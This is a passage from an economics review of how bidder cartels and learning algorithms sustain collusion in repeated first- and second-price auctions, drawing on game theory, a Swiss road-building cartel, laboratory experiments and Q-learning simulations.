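Substituting the grid values and clearing the fractions gives m ≥ 2(m − 1)(1 − δ) + δ, which rearranges to

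δ ≥ (m − 2)/(2m − 3).

For m = 19 the minimum is 17/35, or 0.49, and on a very fine grid it approaches 1/2.

In the rotation scheme from the earlier example, the designated winner bids b₂ and the other bids b₁. The bidder with the stronger temptation is the one whose turn it is to lose. It earns nothing now and 1 − b₂ in every second auction starting with the next, a stream worth δ(1 − b₂)/(1 − δ²). Banchio and Skrzypacz require this to be at least as large as the value of defecting:

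δ(1 − b₂)/(1 − δ²) ≥ (1 − b₂) + δ(1 − bₘ)/(2(1 − δ)).

The solution is δ ≥ ½√((10m − 11)/(2m − 3)) − ½, so the minimum δ is 0.63 for m = 19. As the grid becomes very fine, b₂ and the profit from competing both shrink to zero, so the condition approaches δ + δ² ≥ 1 and the minimum falls to about 0.62.

Rotation requires more patience than equal low bids because a bidder can gain more by defecting. Defecting when it is due to lose raises its chance of winning from zero to one, whereas defecting from equal low bids raises it only from one half to one.

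In a second-price auction, bidders need slightly more patience to sustain equal low bids than in a first-price auction, because a defector pays the rival's b₁ instead of its own b₂. The minimum discount factor is m/(2m − 1). Rotation requires almost no patience, and its minimum is 1/(2m − 1). The designated winner bids 0.95 but pays the loser's bid of 0.05. A defector would have to match the bid of 0.95, and would then win half the time at a profit of 0.05.

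| Scheme | First-price | Second-price |
|---|---|---|
| Equal low bids, m = 19 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Equal low bids, very fine grid | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Rotation, m = 19 | 0.63 | 0.03 |
| Rotation, very fine grid | 0.62 | 0 |

These thresholds are low by commercial standards. A firm that discounts the future at 5 per cent a year and bids once a year has a δ of about 0.95, and software that bids thousands of times a day has a δ very close to 1. But δ also depends on the chance of meeting the same rival again. If that chance is only one half, rotation fails in a first-price auction no matter how patient the firms are.

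Cartels are also harder to sustain with more bidders. In the fine-grid calculation with n bidders, equal low bids need δ of at least 1 − 1/n, while rotation needs δⁿ⁻¹ + δⁿ ≥ 1, because a member that has just won must wait for everyone else's turn. With four bidders, the minimum δ is 0.75 for equal low bids and 0.82 for rotation. With ten, it is 0.90 and about 0.93. This supports the OECD's advice that markets with few bidders suit cartels.

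The calculation also assumes that the punishment never ends. Neither bidder can gain by abandoning the punishment alone, because the best reply to a bid of 0.95 is to bid 0.95. But both bidders lose heavily during the punishment and would gain by agreeing to forgive the defector. If members expect forgiveness, a defector loses less, and the scheme needs more patience than the table indicates. Experiments are needed to show how bidders actually respond to a defection.

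### What members must observe

A cartel can punish only the defections it notices, and what it notices depends partly on what the seller publishes. Equal low bids are hard to police if each bidder learns only who won, because a loser can't tell whether it lost the coin toss or its rival bid 0.10. Publishing all the bids solves this, but publishing only the winning bid is also enough here, since a defector profits only by winning, and its bid of 0.10 would then be published.

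Rotation works with less information, because members need to know only who won. A member who wins out of turn has defected. A seller that hides its bid records but announces its winners therefore still gives a rotation cartel enough information to detect defection.

The disclosure rule also slightly changes the minimum δ needed to sustain rotation. Banchio and Skrzypacz assume that the defector bids b₂, but the designated winner already bids b₂, so the defector only ties and would have to bid b₃ to win outright. Their formula still holds if the seller announces only the winner's name, because a defector that loses the tie-break goes unnoticed and can continue as before. If the seller publishes all the bids, the defector is punished even when it loses the tie-break. The best defection is then b₃, which earns slightly less, and for m = 19 the minimum δ falls from 0.63 to 0.61. On a very fine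 grid, the minimum is 0.62 in both cases.

Names also matter when bidders have never communicated and can observe only past winners, the case considered in *Modeling tacit collusion in auctions*. At the start, nothing distinguishes the bidders, so a strategy cannot assign anyone a turn. A bidder acquires a name by winning. Collusion is impossible unless strategies use these names, in which case sufficiently patient bidders can overcome the lack of communication, while impatient ones face tighter limits. Banchio and Skrzypacz suggest a simple way for two bidders to start such a rotation, in which both bid the same amount in the first auction and the winner lets the other win the next one.

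When values are private and change from one auction to the next, cartel members also want each item to go to the member who values it most. Marshall and Marx report that a ring that includes every bidder can earn more than it would by competing or simply taking turns, without communicating or seeing any bids, if its members are patient. A bidder that wins now gives up some of its expected future wins, which discourages it from bidding aggressively for items it barely wants. Such a ring still earns less than a perfect cartel, though a large one can come close.

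This theory suggests that transparency is risky for sellers, but in Banchio and Skrzypacz's simulations, learning bidders competed harder when they received feedback on the winning bid. Banchio and Skrzypacz acknowledge this tension. Their algorithms used the feedback only to update profit estimates. An algorithm that remembered recent bids could also use it to recognise defection, and Banchio and Skrzypacz warn that disclosure might then encourage schemes such as rotation.

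### Messages and promised wins

Members who can talk before each auction can do better still, because promises of future wins can replace side payments. In Aoyagi's 2003 scheme for two bidders, for example, both report their values to a coordinator before each auction. The bidder with the higher report bids the reserve price and the other stays out.

This arrangement would fail if bidders exaggerated their values, so the coordinator may penalize a bidder after each win, with a probability that rises with the value it reported. The penalty gives the other bidder priority for a fixed number of auctions. If there is no reserve price, the other bidder wins all of them. A bidder that exaggerates therefore wins an item it does not much want and risks missing several that it may want more.

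Aoyagi calculates that, with uniform values and no reserve price, this scheme earns 89 per cent of a perfect cartel's profit, compared with 75 per cent for blind rotation and 50 per cent for competition. The scheme loses the other 11 per cent in the penalty phases, when the item sometimes goes to the bidder who values it less.

A δ of 0.95 is enough to sustain the scheme. Strict alternation also needs a higher δ here than it does with known values, because a bidder whose turn it is to lose may value the item at close to 1. That bidder could earn almost 1 by defecting, while each of its future turns to win is worth only 1/2 on average. If defection leads to permanent competition, the required δ is about 0.91.

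When there is no reserve price, the seller receives nothing under either Aoyagi's scheme or blind rotation. In this model, messages between bidders raise the cartel's profit by allocating the items more efficiently, without increasing the seller's loss. They can still harm the seller indirectly, because bidders have more reason to form and maintain a more profitable cartel.

The scheme also depends on bidders' values being drawn anew for each auction. If one bidder always valued the items more, turns given to the other bidder would be wasted. Aoyagi also assumes that the seller never changes the rules in response.

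*Efficient collusion in repeated auctions with communication* (Aoyagi, 2007) studies cartels in which each bidder's information can take only a limited number of levels. The cartel makes recent winners sit out and gives the item to whichever remaining member values it most. With three or more patient members, this can bring profits close to those of a perfect cartel. With only two, whatever one member loses in future wins must go to the other, whereas a third allows the cartel to adjust one member's reward for honesty and let another absorb the difference. If anyone other than the chosen member wins, all the members return to competitive bidding permanently.

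Athey and Bagwell (1999), in *Optimal Collusion with Private Information*, found a similar exchange of favours among firms that set prices repeatedly and whose costs change. Firms with high costs give up sales today in return for a larger expected market share later. If costs take only a limited number of levels, the firms can reach the profits of a perfect cartel at some δ below 1. They can do this because, when two firms have equal costs, one can repay a favour by giving up sales to the other without lowering their joint profit. Aoyagi notes that two firms have equal costs at least half the time in Athey and Bagwell's model with two cost levels.

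Such schemes may survive without a message channel, because bids can carry messages. In Aoyagi's 2003 paper, the seller publishes the winner's name and bid, and bidders submit bids that are barely above the reserve but rise with their values. With uniform values and no reserve, each could bid one hundredth of its competitive bid. A bidder with a value of 0.8 would then bid 0.004 instead of 0.40, and anyone who saw 0.004 win could work out the bidder's value. The penalty phases follow as before, and profits can come arbitrarily close to those with explicit messages. But the members need a public random signal to decide when a penalty begins. A seller could make this signaling through bids harder by keeping winning bids secret or by accepting only widely spaced bids.

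These results show that a scheme will hold once every member expects the others to follow it, but they don't explain much about how members come to expect that. Many schemes are possible in a repeated auction, and Aoyagi suggests that bidders will probably need to communicate beforehand to settle on one. The known human cartels did communicate. Aoyagi cites 33 collusion cases in Japanese public procurement in 2001, in which the competition authority issued warnings to 928 firms. In every case the firms had agreed on the winner in advance.

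### A cartel without side payments in practice

A road-building cartel in the Swiss canton of Ticino came close to the perfect outcome without paying its losers. *Swimming in Dark Water* (Imhof, Madies and Huber, 2026) uses the cartel's written agreement and bid records to reconstruct how it worked between 1999 and 2005. The firms met every week to allocate contracts. Their rules gave priority to firms with little work in hand and, especially for smaller contracts, to those closest to the site. Both conditions tend to lower a firm's cost of doing the job.

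Other members could check these facts, so the cartel did not depend entirely on each firm's word about its costs. Workloads were harder to check because firms might hide private jobs. The agreement gave priority on a private job to the first firm that had prepared a quotation for it, which encouraged firms to disclose such jobs at the meetings.

The cartel had strong means of enforcement. Official summaries showed every firm's bid after each tender. Cartel members also controlled much of the local supply of asphalt, which has to be laid within about an hour and a half. A firm that broke the cartel's rules risked losing access to this supply and, with it, its whole road business, a harsher penalty than a return to competitive prices.

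Imhof and colleagues found that distance and workload predicted both the winners and the ranking of the losing bids, and estimated that the cartel raised prices by at least 45 per cent. This is consistent with McAfee and McMillan's theorem, which concerns a single auction in which members can hide their values. But it suggests that cartels can achieve more without side payments than the theorem implies when members meet often and can verify much of what they tell each other. Imhof and colleagues could not observe the firms' full costs, so some contracts may still have gone to firms that didn't have the lowest cost.

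### Which format should be easier to rig

In theory, second-price rules favour a cartel in a single auction, because the designated winner can bid its full value and leave a defector nothing to gain. When auctions are repeated, this advantage shrinks if cartel members all submit the same low bid, since the minimum discount factor (δ) needed to sustain collusion is almost the same under both rules. It does not shrink if members take turns winning. For example, with m = 19 and δ = 0.3, rotation can be sustained in a second-price auction, but neither scheme can be sustained in a first-price auction.

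Meeting the threshold means only that a scheme can survive. Banchio and Skrzypacz set δ at 0.99 in their main simulations, which is high enough for every scheme in the table to survive in both formats, so a lack of patience cannot explain differences in their results. If bidders collude because they understand the threat of punishment, second-price auctions should produce at least as much collusion as first-price auctions, and rotation should be especially common in second-price auctions. Banchio and Skrzypacz's learning bidders settled on low bids only under first-price rules, which suggests some other cause.

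## Laboratory experiments with human bidders who can talk

Game theory predicts that bidders who meet for a single first-price auction gain little by talking beforehand, because anyone who promises to lose can still outbid the designated winner. Laboratories are well suited to testing this because experimenters assign each bidder's value and don't have to infer it from the bids. They can also let some bidders talk and prevent others from doing so, then compare prices to measure the effect of talking.

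### Messages with and without side payments

In *Collusion through Communication in Auctions*, Agranov and Yariv (2017) paired students at the University of California, Irvine, to bid for a single item. Each bidder's value was a random number between 0 and 100 cents. Most sessions lasted ten rounds, with new random pairs every round. In some sessions the bidders had no contact. In others they could chat freely by instant messenger after learning their values and before bidding. In a third set they could also send each other money after seeing the result. Bidders did not have to keep their promises about bids or money.

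From round 6 onwards, the option to send money made a large difference to the results. In theory it should change nothing, since a winner who cares only about profit keeps all the money.

| Format and contact | Average price | Auctions with a price of 2 or less | Auctions won by the higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price, no contact | 50.2 | 0% | 89% |
| First-price, messages | 36.5 | 14% | 84% |
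| First-price, messages and money | 8.7 | 71% | 87% |
| Second-price, no contact | 48.3 | 2% | 80% |
| Second-price, messages | 28.3 | 23% | 78% |
| Second-price, messages and money | 8.0 | 79% | 84% |

Students who couldn't talk overbid heavily, so although messages alone cut average first-price revenue by about a quarter, it stayed above the competitive benchmark of 33.3. The revenue index for messages alone is therefore about −0.1 against the theoretical benchmark and 0.27 against the control group, which had no contact. Agranov and Yariv could see that messages hurt the seller only because they had that control group.

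The likely reason messages did so little is that the loser got nothing for bidding low. Many pairs didn't try to collude. In 35 per cent of the first-price auctions nobody wrote anything, and in another 19 per cent the bidders only exchanged greetings or small talk, as Agranov and Yariv report in their appendix. Prices were lower in the remaining 46 per cent, where at least one bidder brought up values, bids or strategy. Those pairs also gave the item to the higher-value bidder less often, 75 per cent of the time against 93 per cent for silent pairs. Bidders who lied about their values mostly understated them. (Pairs chose whether to talk, so these comparisons are weaker evidence than those between treatments.)

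When bidders could send money, they talked much more and lied less. In the first-price auctions they discussed their values 87 per cent of the time and their bids 73 per cent of the time. About two thirds of the stated values were true, and bidders who announced a bid kept to it 92 per cent of the time. In most auctions, both bidders revealed their values and then bid almost nothing, with the higher-value bidder slightly ahead, and the winner shared the profit afterwards. When the price was 2 or less, 85 per cent of winners sent the loser more than two cents, compared with only 17 per cent when the price was higher. Winners who sent money gave up 44 per cent of their profit on average, and most often exactly half.

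When two bidders expect to split the profit equally, whoever wins, both want the item to go to whoever values it more, at the lowest price. Neither gains by exaggerating their value or outbidding the other. Even a slightly unequal split removes this incentive to be honest. Agranov and Yariv show that if the winner keeps a share α greater than one half, a bidder with value v does best to report αv/(1 − α). With α at 0.56, a bidder with a value of 60 would claim about 76.

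Even in the last round, when the students knew they wouldn't meet the same partner again, 76 per cent of first-price auctions ended at a price of 2 or less, and 84 per cent of the winners in those auctions paid. The students also didn't learn to cheat with practice. The share of first-price auctions ending at such low prices rose from 52 per cent in the first five rounds to 71 per cent later.

Real cartels have paid losers in much the same way. Agranov and Yariv count 438 bid-rigging cases among the US Justice Department's antitrust filings since 1994, and they find mentions of transfers in the department's documents for 148 of them. In one case, contractors bidding for electrical work at Raleigh-Durham Airport agreed that a firm called A-A-A would bid lowest. A-A-A paid the others after receiving the final payment for the job.

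### Bribes, and what happens when they fail

The payments in Irvine came after the auction and depended on trust. Llorente-Saguer and Zultan instead tested a binding bribe that one bidder, the proposer, could offer the other, the responder, to stay out of the auction. In Bonn, 192 participants played 50 rounds with changing partners. Half of them played with bribes and half without. After each round they saw both bidders' values and bids, so they had ample opportunity to learn the predicted behaviour.

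Theory predicted no bribes in the first-price format, but proposers offered similar amounts under both formats, and responders accepted in 506 of 1,200 auctions (42 per cent) under each. The prediction covers only bidders who don't randomise, so the participants may have been playing some other equilibrium.

Responders with high values (above 80) refused 82 per cent of the offers that would have paid them more than they could expect to earn from the auction. Llorente-Saguer and Zultan suspect that fairness played a part, since the average offer was only about a third of the proposer's value.

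The failed offers also had an effect, but only in first-price auctions. High-value proposers tended to make generous offers, and low-value responders tended to accept them. The auctions that went ahead therefore had mostly low-value proposers, with an average value of 41, and high-value responders, with an average of 62. A responder who had just refused an offer could expect a low-value rival and bid further below their own value. Without bribery, bids rose by 0.56 for each extra point of value. After a failed offer, they rose by 0.49 for proposers and 0.41 for responders. The bidder with the lower value won 18 per cent of these auctions, against 11 per cent without bribery. In second-price auctions, where a bidder's best bid doesn't depend on the rival's value, the figure stayed at about 3 per cent.

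Bribery cut average first-price revenue from 38.9 to 19.0. Most of the loss came from accepted bribes, which left the seller with nothing. But auctions that followed a failed offer raised only 33.0, and by simple arithmetic they account for about a sixth of the seller's total loss. The bidders in those auctions had not agreed to anything, and their bids were on average close to the most profitable replies to their opponents' bids. A drop in prices after bidders communicate therefore does not prove an agreement, because communication also changes what bidders believe about each other. The same caution applies when the bidders are language models.

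### Taking turns and breaking promises

Bidders who can't pay each other can still collude by taking turns winning. In an early experiment by Isaac and Walker (1985), bidders met face to face between repeated first-price auctions but were not allowed to discuss their values or side payments, and they colluded mainly in this way.

Agranov and Yariv found a similar result when they kept pairs together. After each round the game had a 10 per cent chance of ending, and the bidders could not send each other money. Repetition alone had no effect in the first-price auctions, where the average price was 51.7. When bidders could also chat, the average price fell to 32.5, and 45 per cent of auctions ended near the minimum price. Much of the relevant conversation was about taking turns to win. Over ten rounds the winner changed 5.9 times on average, against 4.5 expected by chance, and a noticeable number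 of pairs alternated almost perfectly. The bidder with the higher value won only 77 per cent of the time. These figures are rough because they come from only 12 pairs without chat and 13 with it.

A 90 per cent chance of continuing works like a δ of 0.9, slightly below the 0.91 that strict alternation needs when values are private and the punishment is equilibrium bidding. But people overbid when they compete, so a return to competition reduces their profits more than the theory assumes, which should make rotation easier to sustain. Hu, Offerman and Onderstal (2011) offered a related explanation for their finding that binding cartels formed more often in first-price than in ascending auctions.

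In *Collusion and the Choice of Auction*, Hinloopen and Onderstal (2010) replaced free chat with a vote so they could measure how often people break an agreement. Groups of three stayed together for 40 auctions of an item everyone knew was worth 10 points. If all three voted for an agreement, the computer picked one member to win and moved 2.5 points from that member to each of the others. The agreement was not binding, and all three could still bid.

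In the first-price auctions, 91 per cent of votes were in favour of the agreement, but 34 per cent of the designated losers bid anyway. The winner paid 2.4 on average when everyone kept the agreement and 5.3 when someone broke it. When someone broke it, a designated loser won the item 69 per cent of the time. Designated winners seem to have expected cheating, since about 30 per cent of them bid more than zero, although a bid of zero would have won if the others had kept the agreement. These higher bids raised the price the seller received even in auctions where nobody cheated.

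Some groups colluded without a vote. Among groups that couldn't make agreements, 54 per cent of winning first-price bids were below the competitive level of 9. The pairs in Irvine didn't collude to a comparable degree without chat, perhaps because their values were private. If everyone knows the item is worth 10, a bid of 3 is clearly an invitation to others to bid low, but with private values it may just come from someone who doesn't want the item much.

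Agreements became rarer in the last five rounds, and members broke every one they made in the final two, as one would expect if the prospect of future auctions had been their reason for keeping them. The strangers in Irvine, by contrast, mostly colluded to the end. One difference is that losers in Amsterdam received their 2.5 points before bidding and kept them whatever they did, while losers in Irvine were paid after bidding and could expect nothing if they broke the deal.

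Agreements were even less effective when the losers received no payment and hadn't chosen to join. Hinloopen, Onderstal and Treuren (2019), in *Cartel stability in experimental first-price sealed-bid and English auctions*, showed three bidders each other's values and told them that only the one with the highest value was supposed to bid. When bidders had new partners every round, designated losers bid 69 per cent of the time in the first-price format, and at least one of them bid in 92 per cent of auctions. The seller collected 98 per cent of the second-highest value on average. Keeping the groups together made no significant difference, though with only nine fixed groups, a moderate effect could have gone undetected. In these groups, the designated loser with the higher value bid in 78 per cent of auctions and the other in 51 per cent.

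Both Amsterdam experiments also ran English auctions, in which the price rises openly until one bidder is left. In these auctions the designated winner can respond at once if another bidder cheats, and Hinloopen and Onderstal saw bidding wars that sometimes pushed the price up to the full value of 10. In a first-price auction, the designated winner has to wait until the next auction to respond. Under the imposed agreements, designated losers entered only 45 per cent of the English auctions with changing partners. This supports the theory that first-price auctions are harder to rig, but the chat and bribery experiments did not find them harder to rig than second-price auctions. Hinloopen and colleagues suggest that known values and imposed agreements may explain the disagreement, though the experiments differ in too many ways to be sure. Where bidders can talk freely and pay each other, as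 many real cartels can, the first-price rule has given the seller little protection.

### Students, stakes and penalties

The students in Irvine earned $22 on average, including $12 for turning up, and the Amsterdam sessions lasted no more than 90 minutes. Professional bidders may face each other for years, as the road builders in Ticino did, and can check each other's claims or retaliate outside the auction. That could make their cartels more stable than those in the laboratory. But professional bidders who collude also risk fines and exclusion from future tenders, which none of the experiments above included.

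Other experiments have added penalties. Cerrone, Hermstrüwer and Robalo, in *Debarment and Collusion in Procurement Auctions*, excluded colluding bidders from later auctions. Collusion became less common, the prices quoted to the buyer fell, and longer exclusions deterred more collusion. *Choosing between explicit cartel formation and tacit collusion* reports a cartel experiment with chat in which participants were less likely to discuss price fixing explicitly when they faced sanctions, and average prices were lower when the talk was less explicit. Firms would therefore probably be less open in writing than the bidders in Irvine, who frankly told each other their values and bids.

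## Simulations with learning algorithms

The students in Irvine colluded by talking and paying each other. Learning bidders in the best-known simulations can do neither, and they keep no record of their rivals' bids. Some still settle on bids far below the competitive benchmark, while others bid very close to it.

### How Q-learning works

The profit estimate that a Q-learning bidder keeps for each possible bid, its Q-value, covers future auctions as well as the current one. The bidder explores by occasionally picking a bid at random instead of the one with the highest Q-value. After making a bid b, it updates that bid's Q-value:

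new Q(b) = (1 − α) × old Q(b) + α × (r + δ × max Q)

Here r is the profit from that auction, max Q is the highest Q-value on the list, and δ is the discount factor. The learning rate α sets how quickly new results displace old ones.

Banchio and Skrzypacz set α at 0.05 and δ at 0.99. Suppose two such bidders value every item at 1 and both keep bidding 0.30. Each earns 0.70 half the time, or 0.35 on average, so the Q-value of 0.30 settles at 0.35/(1 − 0.99) = 35. One bidder now tries 0.35, which has a Q-value of 34.5, and wins, for a profit of 0.65. The new Q-value is

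0.95 × 34.5 + 0.05 × (0.65 + 0.99 × 35) = 34.54.

If the rival stays at 0.30, it takes 20 such wins for the Q-value of 0.35 to overtake that of 0.30. If the bid had lost, its Q-value would have moved to 34.51, which is hardly different. Almost all of a Q-value is expected future profit, so the algorithm is slow to tell good bids from bad ones. The other 18 Q-values do not change, however long ago the algorithm last tried those bids.

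### Low bids under first-price rules only

Banchio and Skrzypacz gave two of these bidders 19 possible bids, from 0.05 to 0.95, and ran 1,000 simulations of a million auctions each. They counted a simulation as settled if neither bidder's preferred bid had changed in the last 1,000 auctions, and discarded the few that had not settled. In second-price auctions both bidders ended at 0.95. First-price simulations ended at a wide range of bids, nearly always with the two bidders equal, and the seller's revenue averaged 0.24. The revenue index is

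(0.24 − 0.95) / (0.05 − 0.95) = 0.79,

and so is the profit index.

Patience cannot explain the difference, given the δ thresholds above. These algorithms could not follow a rotation scheme anyway, because they don't store who won the last auction.

### How bids come back down

In the earlier example, bidders A and B both bid 0.30. Through exploration, A eventually finds that 0.35 earns more because it wins every time, and switches to it. B now loses every auction, so its Q-value for 0.30 falls until it starts trying other bids. Bids below 0.35 also lose. If B bids above 0.35, it wins and A has to start searching. The search pauses only when both happen to make the same bid, such as 0.35, and each wins half the time.

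At 0.35 each bidder earns only 0.325 on average, and the Q-value of that bid drifts down towards 32.5. A's Q-value for 0.30 is still close to 35, because A has not bid 0.30 since the two were sharing the wins there. A therefore returns to 0.30. B's profits have been falling too, so B also tries other bids. If both happen to try lower bids at about the same time, they earn more and keep bidding low for a while.

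Second-price rules don't create this downward pull. If its rival bids 0.30, a bidder wins and pays 0.30 whether it bids 0.35 or 0.95, so it has no reason to move closer to the rival's bid. When the two next make equal bids, they tend to be higher than under first-price rules. If both are bidding 0.95 and one explores a lower bid, the other gains nothing by following, whereas in a first-price auction it would gain by dropping to just above the rival's new bid.

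Banchio and Skrzypacz acknowledge that the exact path of two algorithms that each choose among 19 bids is hard to trace. They based this account on their simulations and on theory about simpler games. Whether the algorithms' responses work as punishment is a separate question, and testing it requires experiments that force one bidder to defect.

### Testing other explanations

The bidders may have stopped exploring before they found anything better. The chance of exploring starts at 2.5 per cent and shrinks quickly, so each bidder makes only about 125 random bids in a million auctions. Most of the early search happens because the starting Q-values are higher than any bid can earn. When the algorithm tries a bid, that bid's Q-value falls, and the algorithm moves on to another. To test whether more exploration would change the result, Banchio and Skrzypacz ran 100 million auctions with a constant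 exploration rate of 0.1 per cent. First-price bidders still bid low most of the time, moving between several pairs of low bids without settling on one.

The second-price format might also just be easier to learn, because bidding one's value is best whatever the rival does. To check this, they simulated hybrid auctions in which the winner pays a weighted average of the two bids. With any weight on the winner's own bid, no strategy is best whatever the rival does. Yet bidding stayed fully competitive when that weight was small, and low bids became more common only gradually as it grew.

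Bidders are also less likely to find a more profitable bid by chance in a first-price auction. If both bid 0.35, either one would gain from any higher bid under second-price rules, but only from a bid of 0.40 to 0.65 under first-price rules. When Banchio and Skrzypacz removed this difference by letting bidders explore only the bids directly above and below their current one, the results barely changed.

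When both bidders started at a low bid of 0.40 with ten times the usual exploration rate, second-price bids rose back to the competitive level while first-price bids stayed low. So difficulty finding low bids does not seem to explain why second-price bidders fail to collude.

The last test added a downward push by making bidders sometimes choose the lowest bid whose Q-value was close to the best one. Bids then ended below the benchmark in second-price auctions too. This fits the explanation, but it is the weakest of the tests, because a rule that favours low bids would tend to lower bids even if the explanation were wrong.

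### Telling bidders what would have won

In the main simulations, each bidder learns only its own result. If the seller also reveals the lowest bid that would have won, as Google does, a bidder can work out what every bid would have earned and update all 19 Q-values after each auction. In 500 first-price simulations with this updating, bids rose to about 0.90. Neither bidder gains by moving from 0.90 to 0.95, because that would double its chance of winning but halve its profit from a win.

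The extra information keeps the old Q-values up to date. When A and B meet at 0.35, each can now see that a bid of 0.30 would have lost. The Q-value of 0.30 therefore falls with every auction instead of staying near 35, and neither bidder returns to it. The bid that looks best is always the one just above the rival's, so bids climb step by step. If both bidders happen to explore low bids at the same time, their bids may drop together, but they soon start climbing again.

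Disclosure is therefore an easy remedy against bidders without memory. But the change that Banchio and Skrzypacz warn about is small. A bidder that stored the last two bids could keep separate Q-values for each pair of bids, and so learn to respond to its rival's last bid.

### Reserve prices and extra bidders

A reserve price of 0.20 helped the seller much less than disclosure did. First-price outcomes looked roughly like the original ones with everything below 0.20 cut off, so the reserve set a minimum price but did little to increase competition above it.

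A reserve price may even make it easier for bidders to coordinate on the lowest allowed bid. Without a reserve, bids average 0.24 rather than falling to 0.05, because a bid of 0.05 almost never beats a rival that is still bidding at random, and the algorithm learns early to avoid it. Banchio and Skrzypacz tested this explanation by adding negative bids, which amount to staying out of the auction. A bid of 0.05 then won almost 30 per cent of the time against a random rival, and more simulations ended at the lowest positive bids. A reserve may have the same effect, since bids below it also amount to staying out.

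Adding a third learning bidder made low bids harder to sustain when δ was 0.99, but low bids returned when δ was 0.999. Second-price auctions stayed competitive throughout.

Banchio and Skrzypacz also added an outside bidder that bids at random between 0 and 1. The two learning bidders would then earn most by both bidding 0.50, but they mostly ended at 0.60 or 0.65. If both bid b, they beat the outsider with probability b and earn b(1 − b) between them, which is 0.25 at 0.50, 0.24 at 0.60, 0.23 at 0.65 and 0.05 at the competitive bid of 0.95. The learning bidders therefore still collected more than 90 per cent of the most they could earn. Banchio and Skrzypacz describe this outcome as a significant reduction in the gains from collusion, but the arithmetic suggests otherwise. The outsider hurt the learning bidders mainly by lowering the maximum they could earn, which is 0.95 without it.

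### Other settings and other algorithms

Bichler and colleagues repeated the first-price simulation 100 times, with 500,000 auctions each, and changed the settings. The starting Q-values were crucial. Banchio and Skrzypacz's bidders start with every Q-value at 100. When Bichler and colleagues started them at zero and kept the exploration rate constant, both bidders converged to the competitive benchmark. Cutting δ to 0.25 also brought bids close to that benchmark. They suggest that high starting values favor low bids, because a bidder can get stuck on a low bid while its Q-values are still large.

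They also matched Q-learning against Exp3, an algorithm that always chooses at random but gives more weight to bids that have earned high profits. Two Exp3 bidders reached the benchmark quickly, and a Q-learning bidder facing Exp3 reached it more slowly. Most other pairings were competitive too. The exceptions paired certain Q-learning bidders with one of two simple algorithms. One of these, UCB1, adds a bonus to the average profit of bids it has rarely tried, then picks the bid with the highest total.

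UCB1 involves no randomness, which may affect whether bidders using it collude. Rawat cites a proof by Douglas and colleagues that learners of this general type always end up colluding if they choose without randomness, while continued random exploration prevents collusion.

There is also a mathematical reason to expect algorithms like Exp3 to compete. *Auctions Between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studies two bidders whose algorithms drive their average regret towards zero and rarely make bids that have performed poorly on average. If their first-price bids settle into a stable pattern, the bidder with the higher value wins almost every time and pays about the other's value, so the algorithms' owners are in effect taking part in a second-price auction. The price is about 0.5 if the values are 1 and 0.5, and about 1 if both values are 1.

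The theorem does not guarantee that the bids will settle. Bichler and colleagues cite a proof by Deng and colleagues that bids settle when at least two bidders share the highest value, as in Banchio and Skrzypacz's setting. The theorem also does not cover every algorithm with low regret. With some, the price differs from the second price and the bidder with the lower value sometimes wins.

### Ten settings at once

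In the March 2026 version, Rawat varied ten features of the auction and the algorithm together instead of one at a time, including the format, the number of bidders (two or four), the reserve price (0 or 0.5), δ (0 or 0.95) and the starting Q-values. Rawat ran each of 512 combinations twice, with 100,000 auctions per run and items worth 1 to every bidder.

The number of bidders had the largest effect on revenue. Increasing it from two to four raised revenue by 21 per cent of its average. The auction format made almost no difference, with revenue of 0.819 in first-price auctions and 0.813 in second-price ones.

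Rawat also estimated how the settings combine, which helps show whether the average hides a serious problem in a few of them. These estimates imply that first-price revenue is about 0.02 lower than second-price revenue for two bidders with a δ of 0.95 that update only the bid they made, the closest match to Banchio and Skrzypacz. Banchio and Skrzypacz found a gap of 0.71.

Differences in exploration are a likely reason. Rawat's bidders start by bidding entirely at random and reduce their exploration gradually over 90,000 auctions, so for most of each run their exploration rate is far above the 2.5 per cent at which Banchio and Skrzypacz's bidders begin. Heavy early exploration would also overwrite the starting Q-values, which had no clear effect on revenue in Rawat's runs but were decisive for Bichler and colleagues.

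Rawat concludes that market conditions matter far more than the algorithm's settings. This is true of the learning rate and the starting values, but not of δ, which was the second most important factor. Raising δ from 0 to 0.95 cut revenue by 11 per cent of its average, while adding two bidders raised it by about twice as much. For two bidders in a first-price auction, the estimates imply that the same increase in δ lowers revenue by about 0.19.

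The results on disclosure also conflict. In Rawat's simulations, sellers earned about 9 per cent less on average when bidders updated all their Q-values than when they updated only one. The difference was smaller in first-price auctions, at about 0.035, but sellers still earned less. A study of pricing algorithms by Asker and colleagues supports Banchio and Skrzypacz's case for disclosure, because updating every estimate drove prices down to cost. Disclosure seems to benefit sellers in some settings, but a seller should not count on this without knowing how its bidders learn.

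Rawat then gave bidders values that change from one auction to the next, and replaced Q-learning with contextual bandits, which estimate how the profit from each bid depends on information about the item available before bidding. LinUCB adds a bonus for bids whose profit estimates are uncertain, much as UCB1 does, while Thompson sampling picks at random from the plausible estimates. The final two experiments used budget pacing, which adjusts bids to make a fixed budget last.

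| Bidding algorithm | First-price revenue | Second-price revenue | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, value always 1 | 0.819 | 0.813 | +0.8% |
| Q-learning, changing values | 0.432 | 0.486 | −11.0% |
| LinUCB | 0.411 | 0.507 | −19.0% |
| Thompson sampling | 0.486 | 0.532 | −8.7% |
| Budget pacing, first version | 4,441 | 4,073 | +9.0% |
| Budget pacing, second version | 4,109 | 3,193 | +28.7% |

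(Revenue is per auction for the first four rows and per 1,000 auctions for the last two, where items have a different scale of values.)

In the experiment with Q-learning and changing values, first-price auctions earned less than second-price auctions mostly because bidders paid too much in the second-price auctions. In theory, both formats should earn the same revenue, and averaging Rawat's equilibrium formulas over the conditions gives 0.442. First-price revenue was only 2 per cent below that, while second-price revenue was 10 per cent above it. Lower revenue in first-price auctions is therefore not necessarily a sign that bidders are holding back.

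### Honest bidding that looks like collusion

The two pacing experiments are closer to how advertising software works. An advertiser sets a budget for a campaign, and the software lowers its bids when it is spending too fast and raises them when it is spending too slowly. Suppose the budget is 250 for 1,000 auctions, or 0.25 per auction. Rawat's first version can bid the item's value divided by a number μ, and after each auction it multiplies μ by

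exp((payment − 0.25)/√1000).

After the bidder pays 1.25, μ rises by 3.2 per cent and the bidder's next bid for an equally valuable item is 3.1 per cent lower. After a loss, its next bid is 0.8 per cent higher. The second version adjusts bids according to the gap between planned and actual spending so far in the campaign.

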